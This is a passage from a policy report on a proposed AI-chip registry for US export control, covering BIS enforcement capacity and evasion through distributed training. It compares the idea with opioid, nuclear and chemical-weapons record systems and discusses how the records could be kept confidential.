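BIS completed 1,840 checks on foreign buyers in fiscal 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Of these, 1,786 came after shipment, and officers posted abroad did about 88 percent of them. The total covers all products BIS controls, including machine tools and aircraft parts. It was just over 1,400 the year before, according to a proposed amendment from the House Rules Committee (2026).

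Sources disagree on how many enforcement officers BIS has abroad. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported 12 in June 2025, and a plan for 30. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, reported 25 enforcement officials overseas and requested funding to raise that to 65. Four months later, RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026) cited an Atlantic report that BIS had about a dozen special agents abroad, out of fewer than 200 in total. Kessler may have included unfilled posts or other jobs.

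| | BIS checks, fiscal 2025 | CNAS plan | Shavit's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods covered | Everything BIS controls | Exported AI chips | AI chips worldwide |
| Checks a year | 1,786 after shipment | About 5,000, for 10 million chips | About 232,000, for 10 million chips |
| Field staff | About 12 officers abroad | One person in each of 30 offices | 232 inspectors |
| Yearly cost | Part of an $87 million enforcement budget | About $11.8 million | Not estimated |

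The rows are not strictly comparable because a BIS check is a visit to a company, and one visit could cover many chips. Even so, if each of 12 officers does about 135 checks a year, BIS doesn't have enough staff to add thousands more visits. Mailing chips to trade offices would fit its resources better.

Kessler told the committee that enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. He asked Congress to raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million and enforcement positions from 299 to 669. BIS's total budget would rise from $235 million to $450 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*. CNAS's 33 staff would fill less than a tenth of the new enforcement positions. But BIS may not know how many people it needs. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, found that BIS's last agency-wide workforce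 plan dated from 2016.

#### How BIS chooses its checks

Between October 2021 and September 2023, BIS did 2,988 checks, 676 of them on goods that might reach Russia or Belarus. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) reports that the eight specialists who chose the Russian cases each used their own method. One looked at shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. Most did not know about or use the agency's main guidance on choosing cases. They searched millions of shipping records by hand and did not record why they chose a shipment.

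Almost 20 percent of the Russian checks turned up a problem or could not confirm that the buyer was genuine. BIS cited this as evidence that its checks work. The result shows that the specialists were good at finding suspicious buyers, but it doesn't measure diversion among the buyers they did not pick. The true rate of diversion could be 1 percent or 15 percent. BIS could estimate it by checking a random sample of buyers alongside its targeted checks.

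The auditors also recommended that BIS work out how many risky shipments it needs to check. BIS refused, arguing that an arbitrary target would push officers to hurry. That worry about quotas is reasonable, but the number doesn't have to be arbitrary. The formula gives the number of checks once an agency decides how much smuggling it wants to be able to detect and how sure it wants to be of detecting it.

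A second report, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), shows that BIS approved between 62 and 238 post-shipment checks a year in China and Hong Kong, which received roughly 1.6 to 2.1 million exports a year. In fiscal 2024, BIS approved about one check per 10,000 exports, a fifth of the rate CNAS proposed for chips. Many of those exports were harmless, so the comparison overstates how far BIS falls short.

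The follow-up is harder to excuse. Of the 642 checks approved over five years, 99 were still open when the auditors looked, and 23 of those had never taken place. BIS staff also failed to add 13 Chinese parties with bad check results to the agency's watch list, and managers learned of all this from the auditors. If the same thing happened with a chip registry, a chip could be listed as missing for a year before anybody asked about it.

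### What the checks would miss

Some entries will be wrong for innocent reasons, such as unrecorded repairs. After three years of unrecorded repairs, a program of 5,000 checks a year would produce about 67 false alarms at the lower of the two published failure rates, and more than 700 at the higher. BIS has fewer than 200 agents for all its work, so poor repair records could make it hard to pick out real diversion from paperwork errors.

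A shell company causes a different problem, because it may exist only long enough to receive the goods, leaving nobody to answer when BIS picks one of its chips to check. ChinaTalk's *How to enforce the chip ban* points out that China's military needs "mere days" to set up such companies, whereas officials can take years to discover smuggling.

Of the 132 Russian checks that went badly, BIS classed 94 as "unverified", meaning officers could not complete them, and 38 as clear violations. One company did not reply and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to be. An officer recommended adding it to a public list of unverified buyers, but the specialist in charge didn't nominate it. With a registry, BIS could at least follow up an incomplete check by going back to the seller that had supplied the missing chips and examining its other customers.

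Rented chips pass every check too, since they stay in the right racks whoever is using them.

Chips sold before the registry started will not come up in a random draw unless their owners have registered them. If BIS checked 299 randomly drawn chips and found all of them, it could be fairly confident that less than 1 percent of registered chips were missing, but it would have learned nothing about unregistered chips.

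An American registry would also not cover chips made in China. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund puts Huawei's output at 200,000 AI chips a year, though the figure is old and comes from a group arguing that China depends on American hardware. A registry meant to catch diverted American chips doesn't need to include these chips, but they could be a serious gap for a treaty that limits AI training, because only the Chinese government would be able to count them.

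### Small sites and old hardware

A developer might also avoid attention by spreading chips across many small sites. Training a large model used to need thousands of chips in one place, because they had to exchange results constantly over very fast connections. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while, then send the others a compressed summary of the changes over ordinary broadband.

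*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a May 2026 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, simulates how far a developer could get this way. It assumes that any site with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s must register, the strictest limit anyone has proposed, and that the developer is willing to train for up to two years.

| Size of training run (operations) | Unregistered sites | Chips | Hardware cost |
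|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 32 H100s | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 | 34 | 544 GH200s (a later version of the H100) | $31 million |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | About 75,000 H100s | $3.8 billion |

The resulting models would be weaker than their total number of operations suggests, because averaging work from many sites wastes computation and each site has too little memory for a large model. By the paper's estimate, the 10^25 run would produce a model about as good as one trained normally with 6.4 × 10^24 operations. The cost also rises steeply for the largest runs. Few smugglers could spend $3.8 billion or staff 4,706 sites without someone revealing the operation.

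The estimates for the larger runs are extrapolations. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, and most of the experiments behind the simulator used at most 16 copies of the model. The two-site result is therefore much better supported than the 4,706-site one.

The paper rates a chip registry combined with location checks as highly effective against companies and other private groups, and moderately effective against governments, mainly because spreading out takes more chips in total.

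Random checks would add little. If all 544 chips for the 10^25 run had gone missing from a registry of a million, CNAS's 229 checks would have only a 12 percent chance of finding a missing one. A developer could also register 34 sites with 16 chips each under 34 company names and keep every chip at its registered location, so checks would find none missing. Only an analyst who linked the companies through their owners, payments or staff would see that they were one operation.

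Older hardware makes this easier. Fifty A100s, which Nvidia sold before the H100, are slower than 16 H100s but have more than three times as much memory, so they fit under a limit based on speed and can hold a much larger model. In the simulation, the cheapest way to match the training run of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, uses 31,250 A100s at 625 sites. Many A100s were in use long before anyone proposed registering them.

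The paper's remedy is to require registration for any site with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This would raise the cost of the 10^25 run by about half and require around five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. The registry could apply the rule if each entry included the chip's memory as well as its TPP.

### Deterring, detecting and proving

A registry could deter smugglers without catching any of them, if they thought the risk of detection was high enough. At CNAS's inspection rate of one chip in 2,000 a year, someone who has diverted 100 chips has about a 5 percent chance that a random check will include at least one of them within a year. The chance rises to 22 percent for 500 chips and 92 percent for 5,000.

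Deterrence also depends on the penalty. The largest civil fine is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000 per violation, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. Suppose a smuggler buys $1 million of chips, sells them in China for $1.5 million and risks a $2 million fine. On average, the trade is profitable as long as the chance of paying that fine is below 25 percent. The smuggler with 500 chips would therefore come out slightly ahead even if every discovery of a missing chip led to a fine. In practice, many would not. According to CNAS, smuggling American technology to China has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties, and a shell company in Malaysia may have no money to pay a fine. Prison is a stronger threat, but only to people whom American or allied police can arrest.

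A registry would help most with detection, meaning noticing that something is wrong. The Commerce Department was suspicious of Megaspeed in 2024 but had no list of what should have been in the boxes. Better detection doesn't guarantee action, though. A former official told CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* that BIS officers found suspicious activity at Southeast Asian sites that had received Nvidia chips, and that the department's directors did nothing. These accounts come from anonymous former officials. But RedState also relays the Atlantic's report that three or four BIS agents at a time were guarding Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The department acknowledged this, saying it was temporary and due to threats. The inspector general began a review of the agency's oversight of AI chips on 20 November 2026.

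Proving diversion takes much longer. Of the 290 cases BIS opened on exports to Russia and Belarus in the two years the auditors studied, it had closed only seven. A case generally takes four to five years. In the Megaspeed case, MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation after the June 2025 site visit, and it had not announced charges as of December 2026.

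A missing chip is weak evidence by itself, because prosecutors must usually show where it went and what the seller knew. The registry's entries could be more useful in court, since US export rules already forbid false statements to BIS. A company that reported holding 500 servers after selling them would have broken the law even if nobody found the servers. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes a March 2026 case in which the FBI arrested three people accused of ordering 750 servers, worth about $170 million, with false certificates that the machines were not going to China. A registry would require many more statements, each with a date and a serial number to check.

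### What it would cost

CNAS's full inspection program costs about $12 million a year, the price of 470 H100s at $25,000 each. CNAS's median estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, worth about $3.5 billion at that price. If the program prevented just 1 percent of that smuggling, it would keep $35 million worth of chips out of China, roughly three times its cost. Even the $179 million increase that Kessler requested for enforcement is the price of about 7,200 H100s, or 5 percent of CNAS's median estimate.

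The price of a smuggled chip is only a rough measure of the benefit of blocking it. Washington wants to limit China's computing power, and another smuggler or a Chinese company renting chips abroad may make up for the blocked chip. But a single large military or cyber project could also harm American security by far more than the price of the chips behind it.

CNAS's estimate also leaves out the work owners would do to file reports and remove working chips from their servers. That burden looks small because, even at the lower failure rate of 0.45 percent a year, data centers already replace about nine times as many chips as CNAS's plan would call in. Investigations are a larger omission, because each unexplained gap may occupy an agent for months.

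David Peters, the head of BIS enforcement, argues that enforcement already pays for itself. It had a budget of $87 million in fiscal 2025 and produced $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties, plus more than $81 million in forfeitures. But $95 million of that came from one settlement with Cadence, which sells chip-design software, and did not involve counting chips. An effective inspection program might bring in little money, since companies that expect a check have less reason to risk a fine.

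## What do registers of other controlled goods show?

Nobody has run a full chip registry, but governments have kept detailed records of other dangerous goods for decades. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) collects reports of opioid sales. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) audits countries' stocks of uranium and plutonium, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks what chemical companies make. The opioid database is the closest match to a chip registry because it tracks products that private companies sell through dealers. For years it contained evidence of the opioid epidemic that the DEA barely examined.

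### The opioid database

American drug manufacturers and distributors report their sales of opioids and other tightly controlled drugs to the Automation of Reports and Consolidated Orders System (ARCOS) database. Each entry gives the seller's and buyer's names, addresses and registration numbers, the drug, the date and the number of doses, according to *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation* (2019), a ruling by the Sixth Circuit federal appeals court. GAO's *Drug Control* (2020) counts about 1,250 reporting companies and more than 72 million transactions a year. Nvidia may sell around eight million data center GPUs a year, so a chip registry would record fewer transactions than ARCOS even if every chip had its own entry and changed hands four times.

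The DEA also has a legal advantage over BIS. Everyone who handles these drugs, from the factory to the pharmacy, must register with the DEA, which can suspend or revoke a registration. By contrast, a German cloud company can buy Blackwell chips without registering with anyone.

ARCOS tracks drugs only as far as the pharmacy, hospital or doctor. Patients' names are in separate state databases, each with its own rules on police access. When the Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the system in 2019, Vermont gave police no access. A chip registry would have a similar gap at the data center, because whoever runs the registry may not know the tenants, although the operator does.

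#### What the entries showed

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Red Flags and Warning Signs Ignored* (2018) used ARCOS data to study West Virginia, the state with the highest rate of overdose deaths. Distributors shipped 20.8 million opioid pills over ten years to pharmacies in Williamson, a town of about 3,000 people. They sent nearly 9 million in two years to one pharmacy in Kermit, population 406, or about 30 pills a day for every resident, though many buyers presumably came from elsewhere.

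According to ABC7's *76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills*, companies shipped 76 billion of these pills to pharmacies nationwide between 2006 and 2012, and annual shipments grew by more than half over that period. Anyone who sorted the Kermit entries by pills per resident would have seen the problem in an afternoon.

#### Why the reports did not stop the oversupply

Few people at the DEA were doing that sorting. The House Energy and Commerce Committee found that, until a few years before its report, the agency mostly used ARCOS to strengthen cases against pharmacies and distributors it already suspected. In 2006 the DEA had two diversion investigators assigned to West Virginia. DEA officials told the committee that they had been focusing on Florida at the time and in hindsight should have done more.

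The data were also late. Some companies reported monthly and others quarterly, so the DEA often had to wait a full year for complete data, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019). Analysts could not prepare their list of targets for 2017 until 2018. Some opioids, including tramadol, were not in the database.

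A separate rule required companies to report suspicious orders, such as unusually large ones. It covered about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors, but the DEA's central database of suspicious orders held reports from only eight of them. The others had sent theirs to local offices, as the regulations required, and staff at several offices could not find the reports when the inspector general's team asked. One DEA manager called the central database a "joke". GAO later learned that some offices kept the reports on paper in accordion folders.

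The DEA had approved much of the supply itself. It sets a yearly limit on how much oxycodone manufacturers may make, and its 2013 limit was more than four times its 2002 limit. An official comparing shipments with the legal limit would have found nothing wrong. Commerce is in a similar position with chips, since it both polices diversion to China and approves sales there.

When officials did act, they were often slow. In one West Virginia case, the DEA held back action against a pharmacy while prosecutors built a criminal case, and the pharmacy stayed open for two more years. BIS staff reportedly paused their work on Megaspeed for the same reason. The DEA also reached settlements with the three largest distributors in 2007 and 2008, but the distributors went on shipping large volumes to West Virginia.

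Individual distributors also could not see what a pharmacy bought from other suppliers. When one distributor dropped a suspect pharmacy, another often took over as its supplier. Since February 2019, an improved DEA search tool has let distributors see how many others supply a customer and how much each has sold to that customer in the past six months. The first version handled one pharmacy at a time and gave each company a single login, which made it nearly useless for a firm with thousands of customers. The DEA had fixed these problems by May 2021, according to GAO.

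Chip sellers have no tool like this. Dell, for example, cannot look up whether a small Malaysian company has also bought 300 servers from Gigabyte and Super Micro. Such a tool would help honest sellers spot a buyer that splits its orders among several sellers, and would make it harder for careless sellers to claim they didn't know.

#### What carries over to chips

A chip registry could easily repeat the DEA's mistake of collecting reports without assigning anyone to study them. GAO found that the DEA compared purchases with local population every quarter but had no regular automated monitoring to flag suspicious transactions. The DEA also compared sellers' reports with buyers' reports when field staff asked, about 480 times in 2018. GAO suggested more routine searches, such as comparing what each company acquired with what it sold or destroyed, and looking for unusual numbers of deleted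 entries.

The DEA adopted new analysis software in 2021, and GAO has closed all four of its recommendations as implemented. Congress could avoid a similar delay for chips by requiring specific searches in the same law that requires the reports. For example, the law could require BIS to list each quarter the companies that bought more chips than their buildings can power.

Fast reporting matters more for chips than for opioids. Most of the industry groups GAO interviewed saw little value in real-time reports of suspicious orders, and one representative of pharmacists said that a single order was rarely bad enough to matter much by itself. A single order of chips can matter by itself, since four racks of B300-class chips are enough to exceed the threshold in the November 2026 rule. Chips also lose value quickly. If a chip is worth using for five years, a one-year delay in the data lasts a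 fifth of its useful life.

In other ways, chips are easier to police than opioid pills. Inspectors can't go back to Kermit, West Virginia, and count pills that have been swallowed, but they can ask to see a chip by its serial number three years after its sale. However, a chip can be used remotely, so one in Johor can serve a user in Shenzhen, while a pill has to be where the patient is.

### How the opioid data became public

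The DEA and the drug companies wanted to keep ARCOS secret. About 1,300 cities, counties and Native American tribes were suing opioid companies together in a federal court in Ohio and demanded the data as evidence. The DEA objected that disclosure would interfere with investigations and harm the companies' competitive position. In 2018 Judge Dan Polster ordered the agency to hand over the data. The plaintiffs used the data to find companies they had not known about and to drop others they had sued by mistake.

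Polster's order still barred the plaintiffs from publishing the data. *The Washington Post* and HD Media, which owns a newspaper in Charleston, West Virginia, filed state public-records requests for the data with three of the counties. Polster refused to allow the release, accepting that the data were confidential business information and crucial to law enforcement.

The Sixth Circuit overturned that decision on 20 June 2019, with one judge partly dissenting. The majority found that the companies had not shown any specific harm. The data contained no trade secrets, and Polster himself had earlier written that market data more than three years old carried "no risk of competitive harm". HD Media had published some ARCOS data in 2016, after obtaining it from West Virginia's attorney general. Its reporting had won a Pulitzer Prize and prompted the House investigation, and neither the companies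 nor the DEA could point to any damage from the publication.

The companies also argued that the public already had enough information, because the DEA published totals by weight for areas sharing the first three digits of a zip code. The court disagreed because those totals did not identify the pharmacy, the distributor or the strength of the pills. Readers could not have used them to single out Kermit. Chip sales totals by country would have the same weakness.

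The DEA also argued that if it withheld only the records of companies under investigation, a company that found its records missing could guess that it was a target. The judges were not persuaded, partly because the companies had supplied the records themselves. They let the DEA argue for withholding particular records but ruled out withholding all of them.

Before the ruling formally took effect, the district court lifted protection for data up to the end of 2012, as a later Sixth Circuit order notes. *Post* reporters then worked through almost 380 million transactions, according to Rich, Williams and Tran in *We're The Washington Post data journalists*. A public version now runs to 2019 and holds more than 550 million transactions, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Data overview*. Users may publish results only for groups of ten or more transactions, and may not try to identify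 any person or business not already named in the data.

The ruling is only a partial guide for chips. The judges relied heavily on the age of the data, but an H100 sold in 2023 is still useful in 2026, so a thief or a foreign government could use its record to locate computing power. The argument about tipping off suspects is also stronger for chips, because a dealer who learned of an investigation could still move the servers. Yet the case is a warning against complete secrecy. For years, only people with access to the DEA's data could have noticed that the agency was failing to use it, and most of them worked for the DEA or the companies.

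### Nuclear material accounts

Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as models for controlling AI chips. The nuclear system is the more thorough of the two. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons let the IAEA verify that they are not diverting nuclear material to make them. The agency's standard agreement, drawn up in the early 1970s, works much like bookkeeping. Each country divides its nuclear sites into "material balance areas". Operators measure what enters and leaves each area, and the government reports the changes to the IAEA. From time to time the operator measures everything on site, which allows this calculation:

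material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − measured closing stock

The same calculation showed eight chips missing from the Portuguese rack in the earlier example. IAEA inspectors check the operator's reported closing stock by counting and weighing items and taking samples for their own laboratories. They use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits.

Reactor fuel arrives in numbered assemblies, so inspectors can count it as they would count chips. At a plant that dissolves used fuel to extract plutonium, the material is a liquid in pipes and tanks, and every measurement has some error. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it with an uncertainty of 1 percent, its yearly balance could easily be off by 80 kilograms without any theft. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, so ten bombs' worth could be within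 the measurement error. Inspectors at large plants therefore also rely on cameras, seals and more frequent balances.

A chip count has no such uncertainty, so chips are easier to account for than plutonium, provided that owners report repairs and inspectors can reach the machines.

The IAEA also decided in advance how much missing material matters and how soon it must notice. For plutonium separated from used fuel, the target is to detect a missing 8 kilograms within about a month. BIS has no equivalent target for chips.

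#### Iraq and North Korea

Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly and correctly confirmed that Iraq's declared nuclear fuel was in place. After the war they discovered that Iraq had also been running a large secret program to enrich uranium, using material and buildings it had never declared. The IAEA responded with a stronger agreement in 1997, which gives inspectors more information and lets them visit places with no declared nuclear material.

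In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on a single occasion. The IAEA's analysis of samples pointed to several occasions, so the declaration was false or incomplete. North Korea refused to let inspectors into two sites that might have settled the question, and the inspectors could not force their way in. In 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty.

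Iraq's case shows that a registry needs a source of information besides its own entries. For chips, the best source is the factory, because few companies can make advanced chips, whereas uranium ore is found in many countries. The registry's keeper could count chips as they leave the factory, as Shavit proposed, and compare that count with the registry's total. This check would still miss chips made in China.

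Inspectors looking for hidden chips would also lack a tool that nuclear inspectors use. Handling uranium leaves traces that a laboratory can find on a cloth wiped across a wall, but a warehouse that held 5,000 H100s last month has no comparable traces. A country can also use chips located in another country over the internet, which it cannot do with plutonium.

### Chemical industry declarations

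The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is closer to the case of chips in one respect, because most of what it monitors is the ordinary business of private companies. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make inks and dyes but also mustard gas. The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. A plant that makes, processes or consumes more than a tonne of thiodiglycol a year must declare it. For phosgene, which was a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics, only plants that produce more than 30 tonnes a year must make a declaration.

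Companies report to their own government, which sends a national declaration to the OPCW. The OPCW then chooses plants to inspect. Plants handling chemicals like thiodiglycol get 48 hours' notice, and phosgene producers get five days. Inspections of the less sensitive plants are limited to three a year per country plus 5 percent of its declared sites, and never more than 20. In a country with 1,000 such sites, the average site can expect a visit about once in 50 years.

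Under a treaty annex, governments can mark information as confidential, staff sign secrecy agreements and see only what their jobs require, and a commission of member countries settles disputes over leaks. The annex also exempts the organization from liability if its staff leak something, which weakens the protection for companies. Companies do not have to reveal everything, however. Phosgene producers report their output in broad ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, so a competitor who saw the declaration would learn little.

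A chip registry would need exact counts to account for every chip, because a data center that declared "1,000 to 10,000 chips" could sell most of them without changing its entry. Chip companies would therefore have to disclose more than chemical companies, which can report ranges. The registry could still copy the chemical registries' rules on who sees the records.

The chemical system shows that inspection is possible at plants with commercial secrets. Governments held trial inspections at working plants while negotiating the treaty, and chemical trade associations helped shape the rules. The rules limit how long inspectors stay and what they may look at, and the OPCW has carried out thousands of industry inspections under them. The United States and China are both members and accept inspections, which is some precedent for an exchange of visits to large data centers.

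The Chemical Weapons Convention's three lists of chemicals leave out chlorine because water treatment plants and factories everywhere use it. OPCW investigators later concluded that Syria's air force had dropped it on towns. Exempting gaming cards from a chip registry would be a similar choice, with far less at stake.

The convention's strongest tool is the "challenge inspection," which any member may demand at short notice for a suspicious site in another member country. No member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years. A government that asks for one has to make its suspicions public, and it may be wrong or face the same demand in return. If the United States and China agreed to such a right for data centers, they would probably be just as reluctant to use it, so verification would have to rely mainly on routine visits.

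The OPCW routinely gives each member government the others' declarations, so a country that doubts a neighbor's figures can question them, though the public can't. By contrast, nobody outside the DEA had a similar right to ask about Kermit until the lawsuits.

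## How could the records stay confidential?

A chip registry needs exact counts, so it would have to protect companies by limiting who sees the figures, when they see them and how much detail they get.

### What companies want to hide

| Information | Who could exploit it | How | How long it stays sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order size | Rival cloud companies, investors | See a company's growth before it reports results | Months |
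| Price | Other buyers, rival chipmakers | Demand the same discount or undercut it | Until the next contract |
| Delivery date | Thieves, rivals | Intercept a truck, or time a competing launch | Until the chips arrive |
| Site address and chip count | Saboteurs, foreign spies | Choose a target | As long as the chips run |
| An AI developer's capacity plans | Rival developers | Estimate when its next model could be ready | Until the model comes out |
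| Tenants' names | Rival cloud companies | Poach the customers | As long as the lease lasts |

Capacity plans are sensitive because a rival could use them to estimate a developer's training schedule. For example, a rival that learned a developer had just installed 50,000 H100s could calculate that the chips would need at least 23 days to perform 10^26 operations.

A registry can leave out prices, and it can wait until chips arrive before recording a delivery. But it needs to record the owner, the address and the number of chips, because nobody could check the entries without them.

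### What outsiders can already work out

American accounting rules require listed companies to disclose when a single customer supplies at least 10 percent of their revenue, but the companies don't have to name the customer. Fortune (2025) reported that "Customer A" and "Customer B" supplied 23 and 16 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2025. Revenue that quarter was $46.7 billion, so the two spent about $10.8 billion and $7.5 billion.

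Readers can learn more by comparing periods. In its accounts for the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) reports that three direct customers supplied 16, 15 and 13 percent of its $177.8 billion revenue in the first half of its fiscal year. In the second quarter alone, only one customer reached 10 percent of revenue, so at least two of the three bought less than $9.6 billion each. Even the smallest of the three bought at least $22.2 billion over the half-year, so those two must each have bought more than $12.6 billion in the first quarter, then cut their purchases by roughly 24 percent or more in the second.

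The accounts also show that both are American. Nvidia breaks its revenue down by where its direct customers have their headquarters, and all its Taiwanese customers together spent $12.0 billion in the first quarter, less than either of the two. Customers in China and elsewhere spent less still. Few American companies buy on this scale, so analysts can make good guesses at the names. However, a direct customer may be a server maker rather than the user of the chips.

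Companies also choose to publish some orders. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), executives announced that Amazon's cloud business would install 2 million more GPUs over eight quarters. Nvidia's accounts even give the location of a future OpenAI site, in Pike County, Ohio, because Nvidia has guaranteed part of the rent. The site will have nine data centers and 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment, and the first data center should open in the fiscal year that starts in early 2028.

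Rivals would therefore learn little from a registry about the biggest announced projects. They would learn much more about medium-sized companies, which fall below the 10 percent threshold and don't announce each order.

### Legal protection

Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already protects most of what companies tell BIS. Officials must withhold from the public any information they obtain through license applications, investigations or a "recordkeeping or reporting requirement". A registry based on export law would be a reporting requirement.

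The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but its third exemption covers records that another law makes secret. Section 1761(h) is such a law, so BIS could refuse a newspaper's request for the registry.

The courts have upheld a similar refusal. In 1999 the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group, asked Commerce for export license applications since 1995 for China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia, including applicants, end users and values. Commerce released totals for each country and withheld the rest. In the D.C. Circuit's *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. United States Department of Commerce* (2003), two of the three judges sided with Commerce, even though the export law had lapsed when the group made its request. The same court had found an older secrecy clause too vague in 1978, and Congress responded by naming license applications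 specifically.

Commerce has long argued, including in a 1987 case reproduced by Justia, that the identities of license holders, combined with other available information, could reveal competitively significant facts. The calculations from Nvidia's accounts suggest it was right, since anyone who knew the names of the two American buyers could link each to a fall in purchases.

Under the U.S. *Trade Secrets Act*, a federal employee who unlawfully discloses a company's trade secrets or confidential business data also faces up to a year in prison and must be fired. Prosecutors must prove that the employee knew the information was confidential, according to the Justice Department manual *Protection Of Government Property*.

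Representative Huizenga's amendment, in the House Rules Committee text, would apply the confidentiality rules in section 1761(h) to the new chip record and have Commerce ask the public how companies should share information securely. But the passage that creates the record doesn't limit which officials may see it or how long Commerce keeps entries.

These laws apply to the government but not to chipmakers. The opioid data came out because cities and counties sued, and a court could similarly order Nvidia to hand over its sales records in a lawsuit, even if BIS kept its copy confidential.

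### Who can see the filings anyway

The chair or senior minority member of a relevant congressional committee can ask for any export filing. The committee may publish confidential material only if the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. GAO can also see the filings but may pass confidential details only to Congress. A 2025 law requires BIS to report every year on license applications involving blacklisted companies in arms-embargoed countries such as China (Crowell & Moring, *President Trump Signs Amendment to Export Control Reform Act*, 2025).

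Congress's access is worth keeping, because the public learned the scale of Commerce's chip approvals for Chinese buyers from records a House chairman released in November 2026.

The Commerce Secretary can publish any filing by deciding that its release is in the national interest, and section 1761(h) does not require a warning to the company. The U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information* section, which protects companies' declarations under the chemical weapons treaty, requires an agency to give notice before releasing such data in the national interest. Congress could easily add the same rule for chips, which would give companies time to object or to tighten security at the site.

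BIS must share relevant information with other federal agencies that enforce export controls, and may share it case by case with those that don't.

Section 1761(h) has no express rule on foreign governments. BIS could argue that giving customers' names to a foreign government in confidence isn't "public disclosure", but an official who did this without clear authority would risk breaking the Trade Secrets Act. The State Department avoids this problem for arms exports through a standing decision, recorded in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), that giving license information to foreign governments for law enforcement or regulation is in the national interest. Commerce could make the same decision for chips before answering Malaysia's request for a list of Nvidia's buyers. American secrecy laws would not bind Malaysian officials, though, so Washington would need an agreement on how they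 stored and used the names.

### Contracts and foreign data laws

Data center operators often sign contracts promising not to reveal large tenants' names, locations or capacity. These contracts usually allow disclosures required by law. A Malaysian operator could therefore answer questions under Malaysia's planned disclosure law, but a question from BIS, or from Nvidia on BIS's behalf, may not count as a legal requirement in Malaysia. The operator might have to choose between breaking its contract and losing its supply of chips.

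New contracts can allow operators to disclose tenants' names to regulators and suppliers. Under older contracts, the operator could withhold the names and certify that no tenant has a restricted owner. An outside auditor, bound by its own confidentiality agreement, could check the names. This would answer the main question in the November rule, but an investigator who later wanted to know who had used a particular rack would have to ask the operator.

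Some countries also have data localization laws, which require certain data to stay inside their borders, or privacy laws that restrict its transfer. Serial numbers and chip counts are not personal data, so in most countries only the contact names in a registry would raise privacy questions. China is more difficult because its 2021 Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored there to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval. Huizenga's amendment requires Commerce to explain how its chip checks would work in countries with such laws and to be flexible if necessary. One solution would be for each country to keep its own file and answer specific questions, such as whether the chip with a given serial number is still at its declared address.

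### Showing people less

#### Tiered access

The registry could limit each user to the records their work requires. An inspector needs only the serial numbers for the building they are visiting that day. An analyst looking for suspicious patterns can work with code numbers instead of company names and request a name only when something looks wrong. The registry's operator could also log every search, so there would be a record if an official looked up a friend's competitor.

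American export declarations already work somewhat like this. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information*, the Census Bureau uses them for statistics, while the State Department and the customs and immigration agencies use them for export control.

Confidentiality is harder to protect when sellers can use the records. With a search tool like the DEA's, Dell might find that a Malaysian buyer had bought 300 servers from its only other supplier, and so learn the size of a competitor's order. A warning that the buyer's total purchases look too large for its declared site would reveal much less.

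Tiered access can also keep information from people who need it. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Better Information Sharing Would Strengthen Export Controls, Report Says* summarizes a GAO finding that the agencies that review licenses can't easily get all the relevant information about a buyer's legitimacy from BIS's data systems. A registry that restricts access too tightly would make this worse.

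#### Totals and delays

Regional totals are safe to publish only if enough companies contribute to them. If Portugal had two AI data center operators and a published total of 10,000 chips, an operator with 4,000 could subtract its own and learn that its rival has 6,000. Three operators are not always enough either. If they have 9,000, 500 and 500 chips, one of the small ones can work out that the largest has at most 9,500, which is within 6 percent of the actual number. Statistical agencies usually deal with this by merging small regions or leaving a figure blank when one company accounts for most of it.

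Publishing totals about sensitive goods has a precedent in arms exports. The current Code of Federal Regulations makes the countries, types and quantities involved public unless officials decide that releasing them would harm the national interest.

Publishing the records after a delay protects order sizes and launch plans well, but it does little to hide sites, because a data center stays at the same address. A sensible public version of the records might give national totals after a year and company names after several years, but never addresses.

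#### An independent holder

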